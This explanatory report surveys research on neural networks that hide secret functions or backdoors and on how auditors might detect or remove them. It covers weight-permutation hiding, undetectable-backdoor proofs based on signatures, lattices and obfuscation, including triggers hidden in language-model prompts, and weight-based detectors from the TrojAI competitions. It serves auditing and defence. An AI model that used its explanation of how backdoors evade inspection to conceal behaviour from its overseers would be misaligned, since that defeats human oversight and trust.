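The search is still hard. The 36,864 weights in one layer of ResNet50 can be arranged in about 10^152,336 orders, and Guo and colleagues doubt that even clever sampling methods could handle so many. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take, was refuted in October 2026. This gives inspectors no fast test, because P versus NP is still open and the new algorithm does not apply to NP problems in general, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

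An inspector who knows the generator can search keys instead of orders. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, which is still too many to search. If the key is a memorable password, however, the search can be feasible. At one guess per second, trying ten million common passwords would take 116 days on one machine and a little over a day on a hundred. The theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns all possible orders rather than the tiny fraction that a short key can produce.

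### What finding a hidden network proves

Even if an inspector found an order of the weights that performed the secret task, that might not be evidence of a hidden network. Guo and colleagues took clean networks, trained only on a public task, and tried to rearrange their weights to perform a different task. For each secret task, they trained a separate network, then moved every weight of the clean network to a position where the separate network had a similar value.

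Suppose a layer of the separate network has the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.05, and the clean network has 0.06, 0.29 and −0.13. Rearranging the clean weights as 0.29, −0.13 and 0.06 gives a close copy of the separate network's layer. With thousands of weights per layer, most of them drawn from similar bell curves, nearly every value has a close match.

The next table compares these rearranged clean networks with real TrojanNets. All of them use group normalisation, which rescales intermediate values without storing running averages, so their accuracies differ slightly from those in the first table.

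| Secret task | Public task | Clean network, rearranged | Real hidden network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 92.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.46% | 93.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 89.51% | 92.48% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.36% | 97.39% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 93.02% | 97.45% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 93.45% | 96.95% |

A detector with a 90% threshold on CIFAR-10 would flag two of the three clean networks. A threshold of 92% would separate the two columns, but a more thorough search would probably raise the clean scores above it, because the matching compared only weight values and did not optimize for accuracy. The same matching should also produce a decent CIFAR-10 network from a real carrier, without recovering anything close to the keyed order.

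An untrained network can contain a useful subnetwork. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) started with a Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights, and left every weight at its random starting value. They gave each connection a score, adjusted the scores on training photographs and kept the 30% of connections that scored highest. The remaining subnetwork classified 73.3% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, matching a conventionally trained ResNet-34 of about the same size.

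Their informal argument for why such subnetworks exist uses probability. Let q be the chance that one subnetwork is good enough, and S the number of subnetworks. If these chances were independent, the probability that no subnetwork was good enough would be (1 − q)^S. Although q is tiny, S grows so fast with the width of the network that this probability approaches zero. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports a related result, in which choosing well among eight fixed random values for each connection produced a six-layer network that beat its conventionally trained counterpart on CIFAR-10.

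In all three experiments, much of the information about the task is in the selection. Specifying one order of 36,864 weights takes about 506,000 bits, or 13.7 bits per weight, nearly as much as storing the weights in a 16-bit format. Choosing 30% of 69 million connections takes about 60 million bits. Showing that such a long list extracts a working network from a model proves almost nothing about the model, because the list could have been fitted to it afterwards.

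A short key is much better evidence of a hidden network than a long one. Shuffling a clean network with an arbitrary 256-bit key should reduce its accuracy to chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10. If investigators find such a key on an employee's computer and it turns the company's published model into a 93% classifier for an unrelated task, coincidence is not a credible explanation. They would still have to check that the extraction software is short, since a long program could contain the second network itself. The length of the key and software is therefore a better test of such claims than accuracy, and it also protects developers from false accusations.

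### Clues in the file

Guo and colleagues point out that extra batch normalisation averages can hint at a hidden network. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales intermediate values with averages stored during training. A shuffled network produces different intermediate values and needs its own averages, so in their main experiments they stored an extra set for every key. An inspector can find the extra sets by listing the tensors in the file. Some legitimate networks also keep several sets, for instance one for each kind of input, so extra sets are a reason to investigate but not proof of concealment.

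The absence of this clue proves even less, because other forms of normalisation don't need stored averages, and hidden networks worked with one of those forms with little loss of accuracy. Llama and many other language models use a form without stored averages, so the clue will rarely help to detect hidden networks in them.

The carrier's architecture limits what it can conceal. A TrojanNet has the same layers as its carrier and, in the published version, no more outputs. A classifier with two outputs could therefore hide another two-way classifier but not a hundred-way one. An auditor looking for a specific proprietary model can use this limit to rule out some carriers, but it is of little use when the carrier is a general-purpose language model, because those have so many outputs.

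The training run is likely to reveal more than the finished file, because hiding a second network requires training on a second dataset with the weights in a different order, and the code has to shuffle them. A developer checking its own staff can look for that dataset and code, but an outsider with only a checkpoint cannot.

### Functions hidden within functions

TrojanNet uses every weight in both the secret network and the network that hides it. *Hiding Functions within Functions* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes StegaINR, which instead keeps the secret network intact as a small part of a larger one. StegaINR is applied to implicit neural representations, which are networks that each store one picture, scene or set of measurements. For a picture, the network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the colour there, so running it for every point redraws the picture.

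A small network first learns the secret picture. It then becomes part of a larger network, whose additional weights learn an innocuous cover picture while the original weights stay fixed. Anyone who runs the larger network sees the cover picture. The key marks which neurons belong to the secret network, and the recipient removes the rest. Because the secret weights never change, Luo and colleagues recovered them without bit errors. They also hid climate data and three-dimensional scenes this way.

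In one test, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons was hidden inside a larger one with three hidden layers of 128. A key with one bit per hidden neuron in the larger network has 384 bits, while the secret network has about 8,700 weights. Judged by its length, a key that short relative to the secret network would be good evidence of deliberate hiding.

The fixed weights make the network reproduce the cover picture less faithfully than the clean networks of the same shape that Luo and colleagues trained for comparison. The gap narrowed as the secret network took up a smaller share of the whole. An inspector who has the original cover picture could repeat this comparison, but careless training may also cause a poor reproduction.

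To test whether a hidden secret could be detected, Luo and colleagues trained 1,200 pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair stored the same cover, but only one contained a secret. The researchers used 1,000 randomly chosen weights from each network as input to support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. Three versions of the classifier, trained on 1,000 pairs, averaged 53% to 54% accuracy on the other 200, where guessing would give 50%. With 400 test networks, the standard deviation from chance alone is 2.5 points, so the result is compatible with guessing.

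This is weak evidence that the hiding is undetectable. A random sample of weights discards the connections between neurons, which are the most unusual part of this design because one group of neurons already forms a complete network. A detector that used whole neurons and their connections might do better. Luo and colleagues leave a fuller assessment of detectability to later work.

### A detector for networks that run in reverse

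*Transpose Attack* (2023) describes a hidden network that someone can use by running the carrier network backwards, from its outputs to its inputs. The carrier classifies images as usual, while the reversed network reconstructs images from the private training data. One carrier, a vision transformer, stored at least 21,200 photographs of faces at good quality.

The paper also proposes a detector that runs the suspect model in reverse on a random input and adjusts the input step by step to make the output resemble the average training image. A network that has memorised images can get very close, but an ordinary classifier cannot. The experiment covered five networks, with 20 runs on a clean version and 20 on a tampered version of each. The AUROC was 1.0 for four networks and 0.95 for the fifth. With so few networks, these scores are only weak evidence about how many other clean models the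 detector would flag.

The method also assumes that the hidden network has memorised many examples, and the inspector needs both the average training image and software that can reverse any architecture. It works because a network can be reversed in only one way, so the inspector can run the suspected hidden network directly. With TrojanNet, the inspector has no single known arrangement to test, and would again have to search every possible key, repeating the test for each one.

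*Transpose Attack* also provides some evidence that hidden networks survive light sanitisation. A very small amount of random noise ruined images stored in the low-order bits of a network's weights but hardly affected the images in the reversed network, which were still recognisable after far stronger noise.

Reordering neurons is more promising against TrojanNet and StegaINR, because their keys refer to positions in the file and select the wrong weights once the neurons have moved. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) found reorderings that move every weight of a language model with minimal effect on its performance. Earlier methods had moved less than two-thirds of the weights. Their target was stored malware, but the same approach should also work against hidden networks that depend on a key. It should fail against a reversed network, which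 has no key to disrupt and, like the carrier, keeps working when whole neurons change places.

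## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any fast test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. This result is stronger than the TrojanNet theorem, which does not show that detection is hard in typical cases.

### What "undetectable" means

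In the paper's main example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, to reverse the model's decision. It could sell this service to applicants.

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a model h, with a dishonest one, which produces a model h̃ and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if every fast test A satisfies

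|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

where A outputs 1 when it flags a model. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction. A test that flags 1% of clean models will therefore flag almost exactly 1% of backdoored ones, and its AUROC will be almost exactly 0.5.

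A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it is undetectable by tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it is undetectable even by tests that can read the weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because anyone who has the weights can also run queries.

The definition refers to a particular honest training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models trained one way may be obvious among models trained another way. It also describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't give an error rate for a particular file.

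### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge one in a reasonable time without the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can use signatures to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The altered model gives its normal answer unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the key holder wants.

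An auditor could see a difference only by submitting an input with a valid signature, which means forging one. A fast test based on queries would therefore break the signature scheme. If one input in 2^128 contained a valid signature, an auditor who tried a billion random inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of finding one. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

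This theorem is a good argument for weight audits, since it shows that queries alone can never rule out a backdoor in an arbitrary classifier. It does not show that a weight audit would fail, because the signature check is an extra part of the network that Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide from someone who reads the weights. An inspector who found it would know that someone had tampered with the model, but still could not produce a working trigger. The paper also proves that such backdoors can survive any amount of further training by gradient descent, the standard training method.

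### Random features and lattices

The white-box theorem applies to random Fourier features, a technique that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for a slower statistical method. The network has one hidden layer, and its first set of weights consists of random numbers that training never changes. It computes

h(x) = sign(Σ w_i × cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)))

where x is the input, the g_i and b_i are random, and training sets only the w_i.

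The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers g_i, making them follow a hidden pattern. A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Because of the pattern, adding the secret key to an input moves every angle by about half a turn. All the cosines change sign, so their weighted sum does too, which reverses the decision.

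The pattern comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of random numbers from a bell curve. In one version of the problem, z is simply a random number between 0 and 1. In the other, it depends on a secret list s:

z = γ(y · s) + e (mod 1)

Here γ is a constant, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to decide which version produced the pairs.

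Suppose γs is (3, 4) and y is (0.5, −1.2). Their product is 1.5 − 4.8 = −3.3, which is 0.7 above the whole number −4, so adding an error of 0.01 gives z = 0.71. Anyone who knows s can predict every z to within the error, but the values look random to everyone else. A computer could find s by trial and error if s had only two coordinates, but no known method is fast enough when it has hundreds.

The tampered weights, plotted as points, form thin parallel layers that cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". From almost any direction except the secret one, the points look like the smooth cloud that untampered random numbers form.

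The proof shows that a fast detector could also solve CLWE. Someone with a batch of numbers of unknown origin could use them as the first layer of a network, train the rest honestly and run the detector on the result. The detector's output would show whether the numbers contained the hidden pattern. The proof holds even if the auditor has the training data and all the random numbers the trainer used.

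Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along one direction involving only a few coordinates.

The Fourier backdoor has two practical weaknesses. The key is added to the input, so anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can recover it by subtraction. The key may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that an attacker without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better. The theorem still proves that white-box undetectability is possible, but this backdoor adds little to the existing danger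 that anyone could fool the model.

### Is the lattice assumption still safe?

CLWE is thought to be hard because Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast solution to it would give a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points made up of all the whole-number combinations of a set of basis vectors. One such problem is approximating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, which appears to be very hard in high dimensions, even for a quantum computer.

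In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic shared new results on lattices with the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of cryptographers. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, published on 30 November, reports that the results include a quantum attack on some module lattices. Module lattices have a repeating algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient, and the American standards ML-KEM, for encryption, and ML-DSA, for signatures, are based on them. When the number of components is fixed, the attack takes about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. Against the current standards, the attack would still need vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves infeasible.

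The backdoor proof by Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that the problems are hard on arbitrary lattices, which need no special structure, rather than on module lattices. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind cryptography based on them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured-lattice systems are secure, so the backdoor's assumption is, if anything, slightly better supported than before. CIRG also mentions attacks by ordinary computers that build on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these also target structured lattices.

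A fast algorithm for unstructured lattice problems would remove the guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable, but it would not necessarily give auditors a way to detect it. The proof shows that a detector could be used to solve lattice problems, not that a lattice solver could be used to detect the backdoor. The other theorems do not depend on lattices in the same way. One relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, and the signature backdoor can use any secure signature scheme.

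### A working version

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the Fourier backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Their networks were tiny and took inputs of 64 to 128 numbers. In the main experiment, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. The secret key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's predictions, while a random fake key reversed 48.9%, about what chance would give. In a later version, the real key reversed at least 99.8%.

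The researchers ran six tests for differences between backdoored and clean models. Three checked whether the first-layer weights followed a bell curve and whether any direction stood out. The other three compared the models' outputs. None found a statistically significant difference.

This is only weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. Collins and colleagues also found no significant differences between two clean models. They took this as a sign that their tests were powerful enough, but it shows only that the tests did not raise false alarms. To show that the tests could detect tampering, the researchers would have needed a model with a known, detectable alteration.

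None of the six tests searched specifically for the secret direction, which involved only 5 to 40 coordinates. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness proofs give no guarantee for a network of any particular size, so a dedicated search might succeed on ones this small. They did not test whether the backdoor survives further training. They also point out that using the key repeatedly adds the same change to many inputs, which might leave a pattern in the bank's records even if the model itself appears normal.

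### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to much larger classes of models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no fast test can tell their scrambled versions apart.

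The proof starts with an honest network and adds a check that no input can pass. The check never affects the output, so after obfuscation the network looks the same with or without it. The proof then replaces the impossible check with one that the key holder can pass. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret into a longer string that looks random, makes the two checks indistinguishable. Therefore, no fast test can distinguish the honest network from the backdoored one. Kalavasis and colleagues could not use an ordinary SAT puzzle as the check, because SAT is not known to be hard on average.

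For language models, they also assume that the key holder can hide a trigger in the wording of a prompt, for example in a pattern of typos. Their version for classifiers also prevents people who have seen triggered inputs from making new ones, but they leave open whether the language model version can do the same. They concede that simple defences, such as having a second language model correct the typos, might work against these particular triggers, although an attacker could respond with a different design.

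The theorem compares two obfuscated models, one with a backdoor and one without. Developers do not normally release obfuscated models, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical. An obfuscated network would stand out in a public repository, so the result gives regulators a good reason to refuse to certify such models. The result provides no evidence that ordinary weight files can hide a backdoor equally well.

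Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that does not require obfuscation. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m values, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, no test can distinguish honest models from backdoored ones with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, however much computing power it uses. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this limit is about 0.1, so a test that flags 1% of clean models could flag at most about 11% of backdoored ones. This limit is looser than "negligible", but it does not depend on an unproved assumption.

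The key to this backdoor lets its holder make a large change to an input while the output stays almost the same, rather than reverse a decision with a small change. A forger might use it to make an unrelated image match a stored one. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can find such pairs of inputs efficiently. An honest developer could use the same property to prove ownership of a model.

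Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, applied sparse PCA to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They prove that no fast test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. They argue that any sound detector must accept the noisy copy, since it classifies images just as the original does. But an auditor could reasonably reject both, because unexplained noise in a published file is suspicious and would show up in a comparison with a reference checkpoint. The backdoor also reduced accuracy by up to about 8 percentage points, which could alert a buyer who knows how well honestly trained models perform. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also describes a backdoor for modern networks, but its undetectability is a conjecture.

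| Result | What the auditor can see | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Everything | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Hardness of unstructured lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Everything | One hidden layer with random weights | Hardness of sparse PCA |
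| Kalavasis and colleagues | Everything | Obfuscated networks and language models | Obfuscation and one-way functions |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Everything | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Everything | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Hardness of sparse PCA |

None of the white-box theorems covers a language model that a developer trained in the usual way and published without obfuscation. Such a model might still contain a backdoor that no practical test can find, but nobody has proved that this is possible.

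### Watching the training

An auditor who observes the training run can get around most of these results. The signature backdoor requires an extra piece of network, which would appear in the code. If the model is to be obfuscated, the auditor could inspect the network first and then supervise the obfuscation. Choudhary and colleagues' method changes the weights after training, so the last checkpoint from the training run would not match the published file.

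The Fourier backdoor is harder to catch this way. An auditor could rerun the prescribed algorithm on the same data with the same random numbers, get the same model and wrongly conclude that it was clean. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that they were sampled honestly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. For this kind of model, the client could choose a short seed for a standard random number generator. The first layer never changes during training, so anyone could regenerate it from the seed and compare it with the one in the file.

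To prove that a whole training run followed the rules, the trainer has to do considerably more work than the training itself requires. This also works only if the client knows which training algorithm to ask for. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the case in which the client pays for the trainer's expertise as well as its computers, which probably describes most companies that buy a model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

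In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender can remove a backdoor that no test can detect. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them, and credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

They begin with a program that adds numbers correctly on most inputs but not all. To compute 37 + 25 modulo 100, where only the last two digits count, the user picks a random number, say 81. The program computes 37 + 81 = 18 and 25 − 81 = 44, and then 18 + 44 = 62, the right answer. The user never asks for 37 + 25 directly, so an error planted on that input does no harm. If each call is right 85% of the time, all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

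A similar method works for predictions when the true relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1, but the model has a backdoor that returns 99 when x is 5. The defender asks about x = 1 and x = 3, gets 3 and 7, and extends the line to get 11 at x = 5. With many input variables, the defender picks random pairs of points that lie on a line with the input of interest, extends the line from each pair to that input, and takes the median of the results. The number of queries does not grow with the number of variables, and the defender does not need the weights.

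The defense requires a very accurate original model. For a model with 1,000 input variables, the basic guarantee of a prediction within 1 unit requires the original model to be within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* improves on this when the errors in the true data are not malicious. It also gives versions for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

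These guarantees hold even if whoever trained the model was dishonest, but only for tasks where the defender already knows that the right answers roughly follow a line, a polynomial or another suitable pattern. That assumption may be realistic for some forecasting problems, but nobody has shown that it holds for recognising faces or writing software, so the method does not currently protect users of large language models.

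Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper contains a more general defence, which averages a model's answers over slightly randomised copies of the input. It works only if the random changes are larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and a trainer who knows about the defence can design a backdoor to evade it.

### Checking each input as it arrives

A defender that can reject triggered inputs one at a time may not need to judge the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original model and then receives a random trigger. The attacker must produce a second model whose output differs from the original's on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must tell which.

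The defence needs the trigger to be random, because an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to insert if attackers could choose their own triggers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* instead lets the attacker pick the input, but nature determines the correct answers.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − VC × ε, up to a constant factor in the second term, and never less than one half. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, up to the same constant factor. The defender repeatedly learns a new model from samples of the suspect model's answers, then checks whether most of the new models agree with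 the suspect model on the input in question. A backdoor that affects very few inputs is unlikely to appear in the samples, so the new models tend to give the answer the suspect model would have given without it.

This strategy can take too long to be practical. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of models from examples. They also prove that no fast defence works for all programs of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate any such program, so under these assumptions no fast defence works for every network. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend, but the theorem does not show whether they are.

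Decision trees show that reading a model's structure can be much faster than relearning its behaviour. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If the inputs are random, only about one in a million follows a given branch with 20 different tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs almost always needs a long branch, so the defender can run the tree once on each input and reject any that end unusually deep. In a tree with 1,000 branches, a limit of 20 tests would wrongly reject at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

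## Tests that look for planted behaviour in the weights alone

The proofs of white-box undetectability cover attackers who build a model's weights by special mathematical constructions. An attacker who plants a backdoor by ordinary training on poisoned examples has much less control over the weights, so the training may leave traces in them. Several groups have looked for these traces without running the suspect model. This is usually fast, avoids executing a model that might do damage, and doesn't require the auditor to guess the trigger. But the weights are hard to interpret on their own, so the auditor needs something to compare them with, such as a collection of models labelled clean or backdoored, a reference checkpoint, or a few harmless fine-tunes of the same model.

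### Classifiers trained on labelled models

Much of the evidence comes from two competitions whose organisers call backdoors Trojans. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes many rounds, each with its own task. The American standards institute NIST usually gave the teams a labelled set of clean and backdoored models, then ran their detectors on models the teams could not see. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, part of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, supplied 250 labelled image classifiers, half of them backdoored, for each of four tasks.

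Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, entered a very simple detector. It multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · T + b))

The formula is a logistic regression, where T is the list of the model's weights and the coefficients a and b are learned from the labelled models.

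The networks often had tens or hundreds of millions of weights, but each round had only 120 to 288 labelled models. With so many coefficients, a detector could fit the labelled models perfectly without generalising to new ones. Huster and colleagues therefore kept the 25 tensors that best separated clean from backdoored models, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. They also rescaled each tensor so that its values had the same spread in every model.

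The table gives the AUROC of their standard version on hidden test models, next to the best score by any other method.

| TrojAI round and task | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 10, finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, recognising images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, acting in a simulated world | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions about a text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
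| 16, acting in a simulated world | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These results are strong because Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while rival teams tailored theirs to each one. Another TrojAI team fed a classifier simple statistics about each layer's weights, such as their average and extremes, and scored between 0.72 and 0.99 over seven rounds.

It isn't clear what the classifiers detect. Huster and colleagues tested on round 11 whether backdoored models have larger weights, which a model might need to react strongly to a small trigger. The average size of the weights did no better than guessing. A classifier given the size of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes contain some information, but the difference isn't simply that backdoored models have larger weights.

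Huster and colleagues report AUROC but not a false positive rate, which an auditor would need before screening a public repository. As a rough estimate, if the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch about 56% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 83%.

### Unfamiliar models

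Each coefficient in the linear classifier belongs to one position in one architecture, so the detector cannot score models with a different architecture. Huster and colleagues trained a separate detector for each architecture and found that each generally needed about 50 labelled models. Round 9 had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. With additional training models, their average AUROC reached 0.77. An auditor who meets a new architecture would first have to train dozens of clean and backdoored models with it, which takes a manageable amount of compute for a small image classifier but a very large amount for a large language model.

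A team at SRI designed a detector that works on networks with different architectures. It summarises each layer with histograms and ignores their order. Reese and colleagues report that its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 across five rounds and that it often scored below the leading detectors. Each score covers a whole round, so these results do not show how much accuracy the detector loses on an architecture missing from its training set.

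A classifier can fail even on a familiar architecture if the models come from a different source. In round 13 the test models had different triggers and a different mix of training data from the labelled ones, and the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The only technique that exceeded 0.8 in that round searched for the trigger by running the model.

The order of the neurons causes a similar problem. Two networks trained from different random starting points may learn the same thing in different positions. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the values in each tensor, so that (3, −1, 0.5) and (0.5, 3, −1) both become (−1, 0.5, 3). On the Trojan Detection Challenge, where all the networks started from random weights, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. But sorting also discards information about position,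 and on round 11, where the models had a common pretrained ancestor, it lowered the AUROC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80.

Sorting also helped with unfamiliar triggers. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to recognise clothing, using two kinds of trigger. With sorting, detectors trained on only one kind scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on the other, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 without it. The networks had three or five layers, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

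Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and significantly worse on large, complex ones. They explain that a backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes in a large model, but takes a few conspicuous changes in a small one. In one comparison using the same data and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. The researchers treat this result with caution because the classifier also has more numbers to learn from in larger models, so it needs more labelled examples. Spare capacity may matter more than size, since a model that needs nearly all its weights for a difficult task has less room for a backdoor.

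### Subtracting a reference checkpoint

If a suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a known model, the auditor can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. Huster and colleagues did this where the models in a round had a common ancestor. Combined with rescaling, subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. Subtraction alone cannot help a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount.

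Most of the change in a fine-tuned model usually has an innocent purpose, so the auditor has to decide which changes are unusual. The z-score is a common measure:

z = (x − μ) / s

Here x is the change in the suspect model, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in clean models. Suppose four clean fine-tunes change one row of a tensor by 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and another row by 4, 4, 6 and 6. The means are 1 and 5, and the standard deviations are 0.2 and 1. If the rows change by 1.8 and 6 in the suspect, the second row has changed more, but its z-score is 1, while the first row's is 4.

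A z-score of 4 would be striking for a single row chosen in advance, but among 50,000 rows, one or two would score above 4 by chance even if the clean changes followed a bell curve. An auditor therefore has to compare the suspect model's highest score with the highest scores of clean models.

Unusual rows are easiest to interpret in a language model's embedding table, which has one row for each token (a word or part of a word). An earlier method called E-PUR looks for rows that changed more during fine-tuning than expected for how common the word is, and trigger words stood out clearly in the language model BERT. The method doesn't work if fine-tuning left the embedding table unchanged.

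A backdoor may also change many rows slightly but in a coordinated way. Singular value decomposition (SVD) can reveal this by splitting a matrix into simple patterns. Within each pattern, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The strength of each pattern is called its singular value.

| | First row of changes | Second row of changes | Singular values | Strongest pattern's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
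| Matrix A | 4, 0 | 0, 3 | 4 and 3 | 57% |
| Matrix B | 2.4, 1.8 | 3.2, 2.4 | 5 and 0 | 100% |

Matrices A and B have the same overall size, because the squares of the entries in each add up to 25. No entry in B is as large as the 4 in A, but B's second row is exactly 4/3 times its first, so one pattern accounts for the entire change. A rule such as "when this phrase appears, give that reply" is simple enough that training might store it in one strong pattern. Harmless training for a narrow task might also produce a concentrated change, so concentration is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that someone planted a behaviour.

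### Scanning adapters

LoRA adapters suit this kind of test because the auditor doesn't have to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to find what changed. Each adapter stores two thin matrices whose product is that change.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that computes five statistics for the change an adapter makes to each of four matrices in one late layer. These include the largest singular value, its share of the total and a measure of how many entries are extreme. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score. The auditor needs a collection of labelled adapters for each base model, and the researchers used 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones.

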